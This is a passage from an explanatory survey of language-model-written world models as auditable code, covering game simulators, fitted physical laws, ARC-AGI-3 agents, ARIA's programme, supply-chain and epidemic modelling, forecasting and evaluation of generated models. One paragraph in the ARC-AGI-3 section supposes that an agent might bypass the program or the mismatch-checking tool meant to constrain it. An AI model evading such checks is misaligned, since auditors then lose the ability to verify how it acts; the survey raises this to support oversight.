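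The system learned from less than a minute of demonstration play from each of two Atari games, with a separate program picking out the objects on the screen. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 100 points, while WorldCoder and a standard reinforcement-learning method with 20 million steps of practice both scored zero. In Pong it lost by 12 points on average and WorldCoder lost by 17, while the reinforcement-learning method, again with 20 million steps, won by 17.

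The program for Montezuma's Revenge ran to more than 4,000 lines. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100, and it wrongly let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. The longer program still predicted the complete next observation correctly in only 31 per cent of random test frames. Adding rules that excluded physically impossible scenes raised the number of successful plans from 2 in 9 to 5 in 9, while accuracy changed by only one percentage point. An auditor could read any one of these rules in seconds, but auditing the whole program would mean reading more than 4,000 lines and their weights for a single old video game.

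### Simulators from rulebooks

For board and card games, the language model can start from written rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a model the rules and a few games of random play. The model wrote functions for the legal moves, the next state, what each player can see, and who wins. The researchers' software turned every recorded move into automatic tests and sent the failures back to the model until the program passed them all or the budget ran out. A planner then chose moves by playing out many possible continuations in the program. This method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. The researchers had invented four of the ten so that no language model could have seen them.

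Card games are harder because a player can't see the whole state, so the language model also writes a function that guesses the hidden moves, such as how the cards were dealt. To test a guess, the software replays it through the game program and checks that it reproduces what the player saw. A guess that passes is possible, but the test doesn't show whether the function makes that guess as often as it should. If the training records never reveal the hidden cards, the tests can't directly check the program's hidden states.

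*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduces the advantage of planning with a program on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, where nothing is hidden from the players. Its experiments with a rare rule also show that a program can predict random games perfectly and still not be good enough to play with. This is probably because random players seldom reach the positions where an unusual rule applies, while a planner searching for a win may seek them out.

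### Separating the law from its constants

In the systems described so far, the language model writes both the structure of a program and the numbers in it. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, argue that choosing the structure and estimating the numbers are different problems that need different tools. Language models are good at suggesting possible forms for a law, and numerical optimisation is good at estimating its constants.

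Their system makes one request for six programs that differ in structure, for instance in whether objects have momentum or whether obstacles block movement. The prompt includes 16 recorded transitions. Each program comes with a one-line hypothesis and at most 12 named constants, $\theta$. The software then fits the constants of every program by starting from a recorded state, running the program forward for $H$ steps and comparing:

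$$\hat\theta_k = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \sum_{j=1}^{H} \left\| \frac{\hat s_{t+j}(\theta) - s_{t+j}}{\sigma} \right\|^2 .$$

Here $\hat s$ is the predicted state, $s$ is the recorded state, and $\sigma$ is the typical change in each quantity over one step, used so that angles and distances count equally. Finally, it runs the fitted programs five steps ahead on held-out episodes and keeps the program with the lowest error.

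One of the four test tasks, Reacher, uses a flat robot arm with two links. Let $a$ be the angle of the shoulder, $b$ the bend at the elbow, and $l_1$ and $l_2$ the lengths of the links. The fingertip is then at

$$x = l_1\cos a + l_2\cos(a+b), \qquad y = l_1\sin a + l_2\sin(a+b).$$

Both links are 0.12 metres long. If the arm points straight along the $x$-axis, the fingertip is at $(0.24, 0)$, and turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians moves it to about $(0.239, 0.024)$, roughly 2.4 centimetres upwards. If the arm points straight up, the same turn moves the fingertip from $(0, 0.24)$ to about $(-0.024, 0.239)$, roughly 2.4 centimetres to the left.

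Now take a program that treats the fingertip as a free point and moves it directly in response to the shoulder command $u$:

$$x' = x + g\,u, \qquad y' = y + h\,u.$$

A small turn of the shoulder by $u$ moves the fingertip by about $(-y\,u,\; x\,u)$. The program would need $g = -y$ and $h = x$ everywhere, but $g$ and $h$ are constants while the fingertip's position keeps changing, so a least-squares fit can at best average these values. If the records spread the fingertip evenly around a circle, the averages are zero and the fitted program predicts that the arm doesn't move. Bai and Xiong saw roughly this. The response of their best free-point candidate shrank to almost nothing, and its predicted fingertip stayed still while the real one swung through an arc.

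With the language model Qwen3.5, the six proposals in every run included the trigonometric law. One draft set both link lengths to 1 metre, and the fit brought them to within 3 per cent of the true 0.12. The planner then succeeded in 83.6 per cent of trials. The best of six earlier methods with the same language model managed 49.6, and a program that always predicts no change got 16.4. Of the 17 programs from the earlier methods that loaded at all, across three language models, none used a sine or a cosine. (Bai and Xiong re-implemented those methods themselves and left out some parts that need live exploration, so the originals might do better.)

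A second language model, Qwen3-Coder, never proposed the right law, and fitting never raised its score above 16.4 per cent. Bai and Xiong then had it write a general list of 24 mechanisms from mechanics and robotics before it saw any task. With that list in the prompt, it proposed the jointed arm and reached 84.4 per cent. Separating proposal from fitting therefore makes failures easier to diagnose, at least when the records are good. If the fitted program still has the wrong kind of law, the right one was probably missing from the proposals, and a person who knows about arms can add it.

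### Reading, editing and comparing programs

*VisualPatchWorld* also has some of the best examples of what an auditor gains from having code, because several of its programs had faults that the scores didn't show.

The real elbow can't bend past about 2.79 radians either way. Two runs produced programs with the same equations and nearly the same constants, but only one program included a line that stops the elbow at 2.77 radians. The arm rarely went near its limit in the recorded data, so the two programs had almost the same error on held-out records. Their plans differed, though, because without that line the planner commands bends that the arm can't make. Deleting the line cut success to 82.8 per cent, and adding it to the other program raised success to the level of the true simulator. An auditor would find the line by comparing the text of the two programs, and could test it by editing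 the program and running it again.

Another task has two rooms with a door between them. Bai and Xiong placed the agent beside the wall, well away from the door, and had it push into the wall in each of 48 candidate programs. It went through the wall in 43 of them, and the other five didn't model the wall either. Yet the selected programs completed around 94 per cent of the tasks, because walls seldom mattered in those tasks, and only 21 of the 892 training transitions touched a wall. Such a model is good enough for reaching the target, but a safety rule meant to keep a robot out of the next room would be useless if it relied on that model. Anyone can run this test on a program without visiting the real building.

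The hardest task was pushing a T-shaped block into place. Programs written from a single request succeeded only 12.8 per cent of the time, so the researchers had the language model write a reusable routine for contact between objects and test it on invented scenes. The tests required, for example, that solid objects not overlap and that an off-centre push turn the block the right way. Routines that passed seven of nine tests led to 53.1 per cent success, and one that passed all nine led to 83.1 per cent. Adding a law for how the pusher itself moves, identified from the records, raised success to 92.3 per cent. But the researchers added the last two tests only after they investigated why the seven-test version was failing and found, among other things, that it rotated the block about the wrong point.

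In some earlier runs on this task, the programs had the wrong law for the pusher, and the fit compensated by distorting other constants. In one program the friction coefficient was −0.13, and in another the block had almost no mass. These programs still succeeded 80 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers supplied the correct pusher law, success fell to 52 per cent, because the distorted constants no longer had an error to cancel. Anyone who remembers school physics would recognise that negative friction is wrong, so reading a program's constants can reveal errors that its success rate doesn't show.

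### Interactive games in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of abstract, turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a person seeing the game for the first time. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) then had an agent maintain a Python model of each game, check it by replaying everything seen so far, and plan in it before acting. The system also repeatedly prompted the agent to simplify the code, as a rough substitute for a penalty on program length. With GPT-5.5 it completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58 per cent on average. Rodionov suspects that in some of the failures the agent settled on a wrong model early and kept refining it.

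Rodionov's follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* (2026), tested which parts of this helped. The agent kept a model of each game either as text notes alone or as notes plus a program. Some versions with a program added prompts to simplify it, and the fullest version also added fixed interfaces and exact replay checks. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Language model and reasoning effort | Text notes | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
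|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The checked version always came first, though sometimes by less than a point, and each agent played each game only once. Asking for a program without checks made GPT-5.5 slightly worse. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the checked version completed all 183 levels and scored about 99 per cent. But at the highest effort the version with text notes also completed every level, scored 96 and used less than a third as much computation by Rodionov's measure. (The games were public before this model's release, so some of the success could be memory.)

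A strong agent can evidently act well in these games without writing and maintaining its world model as a program. If that holds elsewhere, developers who care only about performance will have less and less reason to produce such a program, and people who want to audit the model will have to ask for one and pay the extra cost.

Auditors would also have to make sure that the agent uses its program. Rodionov told the agent to plan with its program, but nothing in the system enforced this, so the agent might have chosen its moves some other way. The earlier agent had a tool that compared each real outcome with the program's prediction and stopped at the first mismatch. This is closer to what an auditor needs, but the agent could still bypass the tool.

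### Programs that agree on every record

Suppose the reservoir's operators have kept the level at 80 all year by releasing exactly as much water as comes in. Here are two programs for the next level:

- `return level + inflow - release`
- `return level`

Both programs match every record, including any that the operators hold back. The length penalty favours the second, which predicts that the water would never rise even if a controller kept the outlet shut through a flood. The records cover only one way of running the reservoir, so they can't distinguish the two programs, but closing the outlet for an hour would.

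A language model would almost certainly still write the first program, because it has read plenty about reservoirs. This background knowledge is a strength of the method, and probably a large part of why these systems learn from so few records. But it is also the source of the correct structure, which the replay test hasn't confirmed. Where that knowledge is thin or wrong, the test results would look just as reassuring. The patient models in *Same Predictions, Different Harms* are another case where good predictions don't establish the causal structure.

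Experiments can help, but less reliably than the reservoir example suggests. Bai and Xiong used five short experiments to choose between their fitted candidate programs, picking experiments on which the candidates disagreed most. They compared this method with ordinary selection on held-out records 24 times, and the two methods chose the same program 9 times. When the choices differed, using experiments made planning better 6 times, worse 6 times and no different 3 times. Bai and Xiong concluded that five brief trials were too noisy to tell the programs apart.

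WorldCoder's agent in effect experiments constantly, because each surprise on the way to its goal makes it revise its program. Tang and colleagues prove that it reaches the goal within $D\,(K+1)$ actions. $D$ is the greatest distance between any two states, counted in actions along the shortest route, and $K$ is roughly the most surprises that the set of possible programs allows. The proof assumes that the true rules are in that set and that the planner is perfect. It guarantees only that the agent reaches the goal, so the program can still be wrong about every place the agent had no reason to go.

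An experiment can distinguish only between programs that someone has written. If none of the candidates includes an upstream gate, they all predict the same result from opening it, so a search for experiments on which their predictions differ will never select opening the gate.

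## How experts and AI build a model of a real domain together

The programs in the previous section started from tidy inputs, such as a rulebook or a file that already listed each state, action and next state. Nobody has a file like that for a hospital or a supply chain. The knowledge is scattered across journal papers, spreadsheets, engineering drawings and sensor logs, and some of it exists only in people's heads. Someone has to collect it and sort out the contradictions before the loop of proposing and testing programs can start.

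AI could speed up model building, improve the models' predictions, or make the models easier to check. A project can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a team that gets its model in a day instead of a month has no more reason to trust it. Oversight depends most on easier checking, which is also the hardest of the three to measure because the experimenter has to know which errors a model contains.

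### Seven jobs for a modelling assistant

In the 2024 thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple gives the most concrete list of tasks, under the name "world-modelling ML" (machine learning). To see what the tasks involve, suppose a company ships a vaccine that has to stay between 2 and 8 °C. The box is at 5 °C when it reaches an airport where the air is at 30 °C, and the company wants to know how long the box can wait on the tarmac.

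| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Extract numbers from spreadsheets, drawings and charts | A supplier's test sheet with the entry "5→8C, 30C amb, 5.1h" | A record with separate fields for the starting, final and outside temperatures and the time, each with its unit |
| Extract equations from papers | A sentence stating that the box warms at a rate proportional to the temperature difference | $dT/dt = (T_{\text{out}} - T)/\tau$ |
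| Fill in and connect probabilistic models | The equation, the test record and 200 past waiting times, 12 of them longer than 5.1 hours | A model that gives a 6 per cent chance of going above 8 °C |
| Clean data | Readings of 4.9, 5.0, 41.2 and 5.1 at ten-minute intervals | A proposal to read 41.2 as degrees Fahrenheit, which makes it 5.1 °C |
| Update on measurements | A reading of 6.12 °C after one hour on the tarmac | A rise in the probability of damaged insulation from 5 per cent to about half |
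| Conjecture equations from data alone | Temperature logs from past trips, with no paper to explain them | Several candidate laws, each with a probability |
| Discuss components, as programmers do when they review code | A comment from an airport worker that the tarmac reaches 45 °C in July | A new value for the outside temperature, with the comment attached |

In the equation, $T$ is the temperature inside the box, $T_{\text{out}}$ is the temperature outside, and $\tau$ is a time that measures how good the insulation is. If the box starts at $T_0$, then after $t$ hours

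$$T(t) = T_{\text{out}} - (T_{\text{out}} - T_0)\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

The supplier's test gives $\tau = 5.1/\ln(25/22)$, or about 40 hours.

The 6 per cent comes from combining this equation with the log of waiting times, and it is easy to make mistakes when combining sources like this. The logged times may run from landing to customs clearance and include hours when the box was in a cold store. The combined model would treat those hours as hot ones without raising an error. A good assistant would ask what the waiting-time column means before using it.

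The Fahrenheit correction is convincing because a box with this much insulation can't go from 5 to 41 °C and back within 20 minutes. But cleaning the data can also remove real events. A single reading of 12 °C might come from a faulty sensor, or someone might have opened the lid, and software that looks for plausible data will tend to treat it as a sensor fault. In Dalrymple's list, the assistant *proposes* such patches, so a person can refuse them.

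Updating uses Bayes' rule. Suppose 1 box in 20 has damaged insulation, which halves $\tau$ to 20 hours. After an hour at 30 °C, the equation predicts 5.62 °C for a sound box and 6.22 °C for a damaged one. If the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, a reading of 6.12 °C is about 20 times as likely from a damaged box as from a sound one. The odds of damage therefore rise from 1 to 19 to about 20 to 19. These odds give the *posterior*, the probabilities of the competing models after seeing the data. With two candidate models, the calculation takes one line of arithmetic, but with dozens of uncertain quantities the exact calculation can take too long, so Dalrymple suggests training neural networks to approximate it.

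Data alone may not distinguish between laws that differ greatly outside the observed range, as the two reservoir programs showed earlier. Suppose that under a rival law the box warms by a steady 0.625 °C an hour. After 5 hours the rival law predicts 8.1 °C and the correct law predicts 7.9 °C, so logs of short waits can hardly distinguish the two laws. After 40 hours the rival law predicts 30 °C and the correct law predicts 21 °C.

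The airport worker's comment matters more than any of these refinements. With the outside air at 45 °C, the safe wait falls from 5.1 hours to 3.1. If all the company's data came from cooler months, cleaning or updating it would not have produced that number. Keeping the comment next to the 45 °C value also lets a later auditor see where the value came from and whom to ask about it.

### ARIA changes its plan

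ARIA originally meant to pay one organisation to build assistants for these tasks. In April 2025 Dalrymple's £59 million programme announced a single £18 million award for its machine-learning work. Up to five teams would first share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA wanted world models that people could audit, that agreed with current science and could predict the effects of any relevant intervention. It also asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do, and to forecast how much general progress in AI would improve the results.

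That progress led ARIA to cancel the award shortly before it was due to choose a winner. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November of that year. The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because many of the abilities it would have developed were likely to "come online soon by default". Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

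In the May 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis, Ammann moves the £18 million into tools for people and AI agents to use together. Authoring tools would let a team go back and forth between plain language, diagrams and formal models. Elicitation tools would help people state their goals and assumptions, including those they have never put into words. Auditing tools would reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The plan also includes ways to direct reviewers to where they are most needed and to trace where each choice in a model came from.

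Relying on general models seems reasonable for drafting, because coding agents now write formal models of software well. The case is weaker for tasks that involve people. The chart accompanying ARIA's interview measures AI systems' performance on software research and development, which is only indirect evidence of whether they can get a warehouse manager to explain an exception. Ammann's thesis treats such collaboration as an open research problem.

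Dalrymple's programme has also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware are secure. Dalrymple's reasons are that results come faster in information technology and that AI is enabling more people to carry out cyberattacks. Both are good reasons, but the change leaves less money for testing whether experts and AI can model a power grid or a hospital.

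Ammann lists scientific modelling, including models of epidemics and the climate, as a future application, and writes that verification in those fields may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Auditors who check only for consistency can miss errors that the models share. For example, ten models of a river can be consistent with one another and all leave out the same gate.

### Supply chains and what planners know

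SAILS, one of the programme's earlier projects on physical systems, covers pharmaceutical supply chains. The chief executive and chief technology officer of HASH, a software start-up, lead the project. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes how the team collected knowledge through more than 100 interviews during 2025 with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. The team compiled a library of the processes they described, then worked with the University of Oxford and other groups to turn these into mathematical models. Companies guard their data closely, so the team also generated realistic synthetic data for developing prototypes.

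The interviews showed how much a model built only from company databases would miss. Planners often keep the logic of a decision in their heads, including how they weigh risks and when they bend a rule. They also correct for known faults in their planning software. Its forecasts are always off in the same direction in some markets and still distorted by the pandemic years in others, and it may not yet include a new tariff. Records of past decisions seldom include the reasons, so a learning algorithm could detect that a planner overrode the forecast but not why.

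In a notebook run by the research lab Ink & Switch, Dei Vilkinsons of HASH explains how the team formalises such processes with *Petri nets*. A Petri net is a diagram of places, tokens that sit in them, and transitions that move the tokens. For the vaccine, the places might be "in transit", "in quarantine" and "delivered", and the token would be a batch. HASH uses an extended version in which each token carries quantities that change continuously and partly at random, such as the batch's temperature. The net could therefore include the warming equation from the tarmac example directly.

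Software can then search the net for any sequence of transitions that breaks a rule, such as one that delivers a batch that still needs a quality assessment. If whoever drew the net included a transition from quarantine back to the lorry but forgot to require a passed assessment, the search would find the forbidden route from quarantine to lorry to delivery. But if staff at one warehouse release urgent batches after a phone call, the search would find that route only if an interviewer had heard about the calls and added them to the net.

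Rules need the same care as processes. HASH's draft specification for cold shipments forbids the AI to recommend any action that increases the risk of a temperature breach, but it is unclear what the risk should be compared with. If the box is already warming in the sun, the risk rises every hour it stays there, while moving it by a slower route might increase the risk in a different way. The rule needs a baseline, which the people who run the shipments can provide.

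SAILS shows that a team can turn interviews into formal models. HASH's report doesn't measure whether AI made the building faster, how well the models predict, or whether planners find them easier to check. The report's figure of €4 billion a year for vaccines wasted in Europe's cold chain is an outside estimate of the size of the problem, not what the models would save. The team planned pilots with multinational firms for 2026.

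According to the interviews, users who can't trace how an AI tool reached a recommendation often repeat the whole analysis by hand, even when the tool makes few errors. The tool then adds a step to their work. A readable model might prevent this, but only if checking it takes less time than repeating the analysis.

### Rebuilding models from papers

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started mainly from models that scientists had already published. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers from the company Galois worked with local officials under an early DARPA programme called ASKE to adapt national epidemic models to local conditions (DARPA, 2021). The officials could then see which models best estimated the demand for intensive-care beds and ventilators.

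A larger programme, ASKEM, followed. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), a news site about government contracting, it had two 21-month phases, the first meant to make expert models more accurate, more timely and easier to maintain. DARPA assigned some teams to combine and compare models and others to build simulators from them (DARPA, 2022). Uncharted Software built Terarium, the workbench that brings the tools together.

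Terarium reconstructs a model from the equations in a research paper, so that a scientist can change and rerun it without touching code. Crouch (2025), in *Terarium Highlighted in Science*, adds that it documents every decision, from code changes to scientific assumptions. A standard epidemic model shows why the scientist needs that record. Let $S$, $I$ and $R$ be the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people in a population of $N$:

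$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

If the software drops the term $-\gamma I$ while reading the paper, the simulated population grows, and an automatic check on the total would catch the error. If the paper lists "recovery: 7 days" and the software sets $\gamma$ to 7 per day instead of 1/7, the total stays constant and the check passes. But early in the outbreak, each infected person infects about $\beta/\gamma$ others. With $\beta = 0.3$ per day, the mistake lowers that number from 2.1 to 0.04, and the simulated epidemic dies out almost at once. A researcher who sees the rate beside the line it came from has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

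Pascale Proulx, a managing partner at Uncharted, says a key challenge is presenting results so that researchers can confirm they are accurate. Terarium was therefore designed with checking in mind, but Crouch gives no figures for the time saved, the accuracy of the rebuilt models or the number of mistakes that researchers caught. DARPA's *Integrated HMI System*, a guide to the workbench, says that users don't need to be experts. That lets more people build models, but some of them won't recognize an absurd value, such as a recovery rate of 7 per day.

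*EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a system of language-model agents that takes a request and carries out an entire epidemic-modelling study, from the literature review and equations to the simulations and finished manuscript. Human experts and language models reviewed the results. The paper reports an average cost of about $1.57 per study using models from the GPT-4.1 family, so an hour of an epidemiologist's time to review a study costs many times more than producing it.

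### Forecasting hospital admissions

Better prediction is the easiest gain to measure, since anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents ERA, a Google system that uses the loop of proposing and testing described earlier to raise a scientific program's score. Scientists can give ERA ideas from papers or methods that other teams already use.

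One of its tests was forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates a project in which dozens of expert teams submit forecasts every week for the current week and the next three. The project also combines them into an ensemble, which is hard to beat. Each forecast includes ranges as well as a central estimate. If a range from $l$ to $u$ is supposed to miss the truth with probability $\alpha$, and the true number turns out to be $y$, its penalty is

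$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\, 0).$$

For example, a forecaster who gives 100 to 140 admissions as an 80 per cent range is penalised 40 points for the range's width. If 150 patients arrive, the miss adds $10 \times 10 = 100$ points. The weighted interval score averages such penalties over several ranges, together with the error of the central estimate. Lower scores are better.

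When Aygün and colleagues replayed the 2024/25 season, ERA's forecasts scored 26 on average and the CDC ensemble's scored 29. In a further experiment, ERA combined pairs of existing methods, and 11 of the 26 hybrids beat both of the methods they came from. Fourteen of ERA's programs beat the ensemble, though that comparison covered only three weeks of forecasts. The researchers also give a general estimate that ERA cuts the time needed to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days, but they did not time it against human teams.

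*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) shows that ERA's advantage over the ensemble came almost entirely from using corrected data. Hospitals report late and correct their figures afterwards. If a state first reported 100 admissions for the latest week and later changed this to 150, the expert teams had to forecast from 100. ERA's replay used the corrected figures, so it started from 150.

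The two sets of forecasts scored the same where the latest figure was later corrected by 1 per cent or less, but ERA's score was 31 per cent better where the figure was corrected by more than a quarter. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of ERA's total advantage.

Reading ERA's programs would probably not have exposed this, because the fault was in the data the researchers gave the programs. Bracher and Funk's knowledge of the field made them suspicious. More than a quarter of the gain came from forecasts dated 28 December 2024, and holiday figures are especially prone to correction. The ensemble's forecasts for Washington DC and Puerto Rico also kept starting from levels that didn't match the final data. Google's team then shared its materials, which let Bracher and Funk confirm the explanation.

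A live test avoids the problem, since nobody has the corrected figures yet. In late 2025, Google began submitting weekly forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. In April, Google Research (2026) reported that these forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, who runs those leaderboards, is a consultant on the project. Bracher and Funk cite a later study in which the system led for all three diseases. Google had revised its method by then, so the live results don't confirm the claim about 2024/25. But they are strong evidence that AI-written programs can now forecast admissions at least as well as the expert teams.

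As with the patient models earlier, accurate forecasts don't show what an action such as closing a city's schools would do. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving predictions from reasoning about causes. They inspected the hybrid programs by hand and confirmed that the code contained elements of both parent methods. This shows that the language model followed its instructions, but not how easily an epidemiologist could find a mistake in the code.

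Another Google experiment comes closer to identifying causes. Researchers gave ERA the wiring diagram of a simulated zebrafish, which shows which neurons connect, but withheld the rules for how the neurons affect one another. ERA had to propose circuits that would make the fish swim in response to moving stripes in the water. Google Research reports that the circuits also worked on new visual patterns and matched the simulator's actual mechanisms. The researchers could check the match because the fish was a program whose rules they could look up.

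## When a model runs correctly but describes the wrong situation

A hospital robot carries medicines between floors and calls the lift when it needs it. On 90 per cent of calls the lift arrives within a minute. When the fire alarm sounds, the lift goes to the ground floor and stays there for the firefighters. The hospital wants a world model that shows whether the robot could ever be in the firefighters' way, and three drafts arrive:

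| Draft | Runs | Predicts well | Describes the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the lift arrives on half of calls; no alarm | Yes | No | No |
| B: the lift arrives on 90 per cent of calls; no alarm; the program crashes if the robot cancels a call | No | Yes | No |
| C: includes the alarm and what the lift then does; gives a 60 per cent chance that the lift arrives and a 30 per cent chance that it doesn't | No | No | Yes |

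*Mechanical validity* means that a model runs and is internally consistent. Draft C isn't mechanically valid because its two probabilities sum to 0.9. *Predictive accuracy* is how closely a model's forecasts match what happens. Draft B does well on last month's log, in which nobody cancelled a call and the alarm never sounded. *Faithfulness* means that a model represents the intended situation, with nothing relevant missing or invented. Draft C is faithful for the hospital's question about where the robot can be, because the wrong odds don't affect the answer.

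A few lines of code can find the fault in C, and comparing A with the log reveals the problem with its odds. Neither check shows that A and B lack an alarm, just as the operators' records could not show that the reservoir's gate was missing.

### Safe to use, and inaccurate

Engineers sometimes make a model inaccurate on purpose. Suppose each delivery uses between 7 and 12 per cent of the robot's battery. The engineers sort the charge into high (above 66 per cent), medium (above 33), low (above 0) and empty. In their model, a delivery that starts above empty can end on the same level or the next one down, with no probabilities given for either outcome.

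This is a *sound abstraction* of the battery, because it allows for everything the real battery can do. Write $\alpha(s)$ for the category that contains the detailed state $s$, $F(s)$ for the states that can really follow $s$, and $G(c)$ for the categories that the model allows after category $c$. The model is sound if

$$\alpha(s') \in G(\alpha(s)) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } s' \in F(s).$$

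*$S^3$* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) also requires that every state, including every starting state, belongs to a category. Each real step then has a matching step in the model, so every real sequence of deliveries has a matching path. If no path in the model reaches "empty", no real robot does either. Here the engineers can forbid the robot from starting a delivery when its battery is low. Deliveries then can't empty the battery, because a delivery that starts from high or medium never leads to "empty".

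The proof is correct even though the model forecasts very badly, with the robot able to go on delivering forever on medium. A model fitted to the records, in which every delivery uses 9 per cent, would forecast much better. But it predicts that a robot on 20 per cent can make two deliveries and have 2 per cent left, when two demanding deliveries would need 24 per cent. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) explains that fitting a model to minimise average error doesn't limit how far reality can differ from it, and that a safety proof needs that limit.

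A cautious model can fail to show that a safe plan is safe. A real robot on 50 per cent can always make two deliveries and have at least 26 per cent left, but the model can't show this because it allows a robot on medium to drop to low and then to empty. Peper and colleagues note that finer categories would remove some of these impossible paths but make the model larger and slower to analyse.

Sound models also differ in which conclusions they support. Lützow and colleagues use a pendulum as an example. A small disturbance moves it to an angle of $a$ or $-a$, and the next two readings are the same, so a real run gives $(a, a)$ or $(-a, -a)$. Now imagine a model that can produce only $(a, -a)$ and $(-a, a)$. It gets every run wrong. But at each separate reading it allows both of the angles that can occur, which makes it *reachset-conformant*:

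$$\mathcal{Y}_k(\text{real}) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k(\text{model}) \quad \text{for every time step } k,$$

where $\mathcal{Y}_k$ is the set of possible readings at step $k$. That is enough to prove that the angle never exceeds $a$. It is not enough for a claim about order, and anyone who used this model for one would "prove" that the pendulum always changes sides. Such claims need *trace conformance*, which requires the model to be able to produce every complete sequence of readings that the real system can.

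Nobody has the full set of a physical system's possible behaviours to compare a model with. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that measurements can confirm a model's conformance only for the samples taken.

### Testing 410 generated models

Language models already write world models that run. In Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, the older GPT-4o scored 98.4 per cent on checks of the code's form across seven games, and 33.8 per cent on following the rules. For gin rummy the two scores were 100 and 0. (A language model wrote the rule tests, so some of the tests may themselves be wrong.)

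*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, by Souhaila Djaffal and colleagues, asks whether newer language models do better when the situation is less tidy. The researchers wrote 44 scenarios: 10 toy environments for testing their own scoring, 9 simple games, 11 open-ended situations such as disputes over scarce resources, and 14 scenarios that turn on cultural norms. Five language models turned the last three groups into *stochastic games*, which list the players, the states, the actions, the chance of each outcome and what each player observes. The researchers then applied three kinds of check to 410 of these models:

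- The mechanical check confirms that the model runs and is consistent, for instance that its probabilities sum to one.
- The structural check compares its states and transitions with a reference.
- The semantic check runs through a list of things the model should include or avoid.

In the game track, 134 of 135 models passed the mechanical check, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The mean structural F1 was 0.366.

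To see what F1 measures, take two drivers who meet at a bridge with room for one car. Each can go or wait, so a reference model has four transitions, one for each pair of choices. Suppose a language model adds a third choice, reversing. Its model has $3 \times 3 = 9$ transitions, and four of them are in the reference. *Coverage* is the share of the reference that the generated model reproduces, here $4/4 = 1$. *Precision* is the share of the generated model that the reference supports, here $4/9 \approx 0.44$. F1 is their harmonic mean:

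$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{precision}}{\text{coverage} + \text{precision}} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.44}{1 + 0.44} \approx 0.62.$$

Another model forgets that the second driver can wait. It has two transitions, both correct, so its coverage is 0.5, its precision is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. The two models have opposite faults and similar scores, so it is worth looking at coverage and precision separately. (The scorer for the games is more elaborate than this. It first lines up elements that differ only in name, then follows each game for three moves and compares probabilities and end states as well.)

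The clearest case of invention was in a bidding game, where Claude Opus 5 wrote a model with four bid levels, 0 to 3. The reference has two, and the game's rubric rules out invented amounts. The model grew to 101 states and had an F1 of 0.04, but it passed the mechanical check. A planner that used it could recommend a bid that nobody in the actual game can make.

### Added and missing structure

The researchers found that language models tended to add structure to games and leave it out of open-ended situations. The two tracks use different scorers and different kinds of reference, so the left half of this table can't be compared with the right half:

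| Language model | Games: coverage | Games: precision | Exact matches, of 27 | Situations: coverage | Situations: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

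In the games, precision is far below coverage only for Claude Opus 5. For the other four models, coverage is 0.02 to 0.08 higher than precision and averages below 0.5, so by this score they also failed to reproduce most of the reference.

Some of the apparent omission in the situations may be a harmless difference in detail. Djaffal and colleagues tested their scoring on ten hand-written toy models that should all have scored close to 1, but three scored between 0.68 and 0.78. The researchers attribute this to finer branching than in the reference. Those three models had low coverage and high precision, the same pattern that the researchers interpret as omission in the situations.

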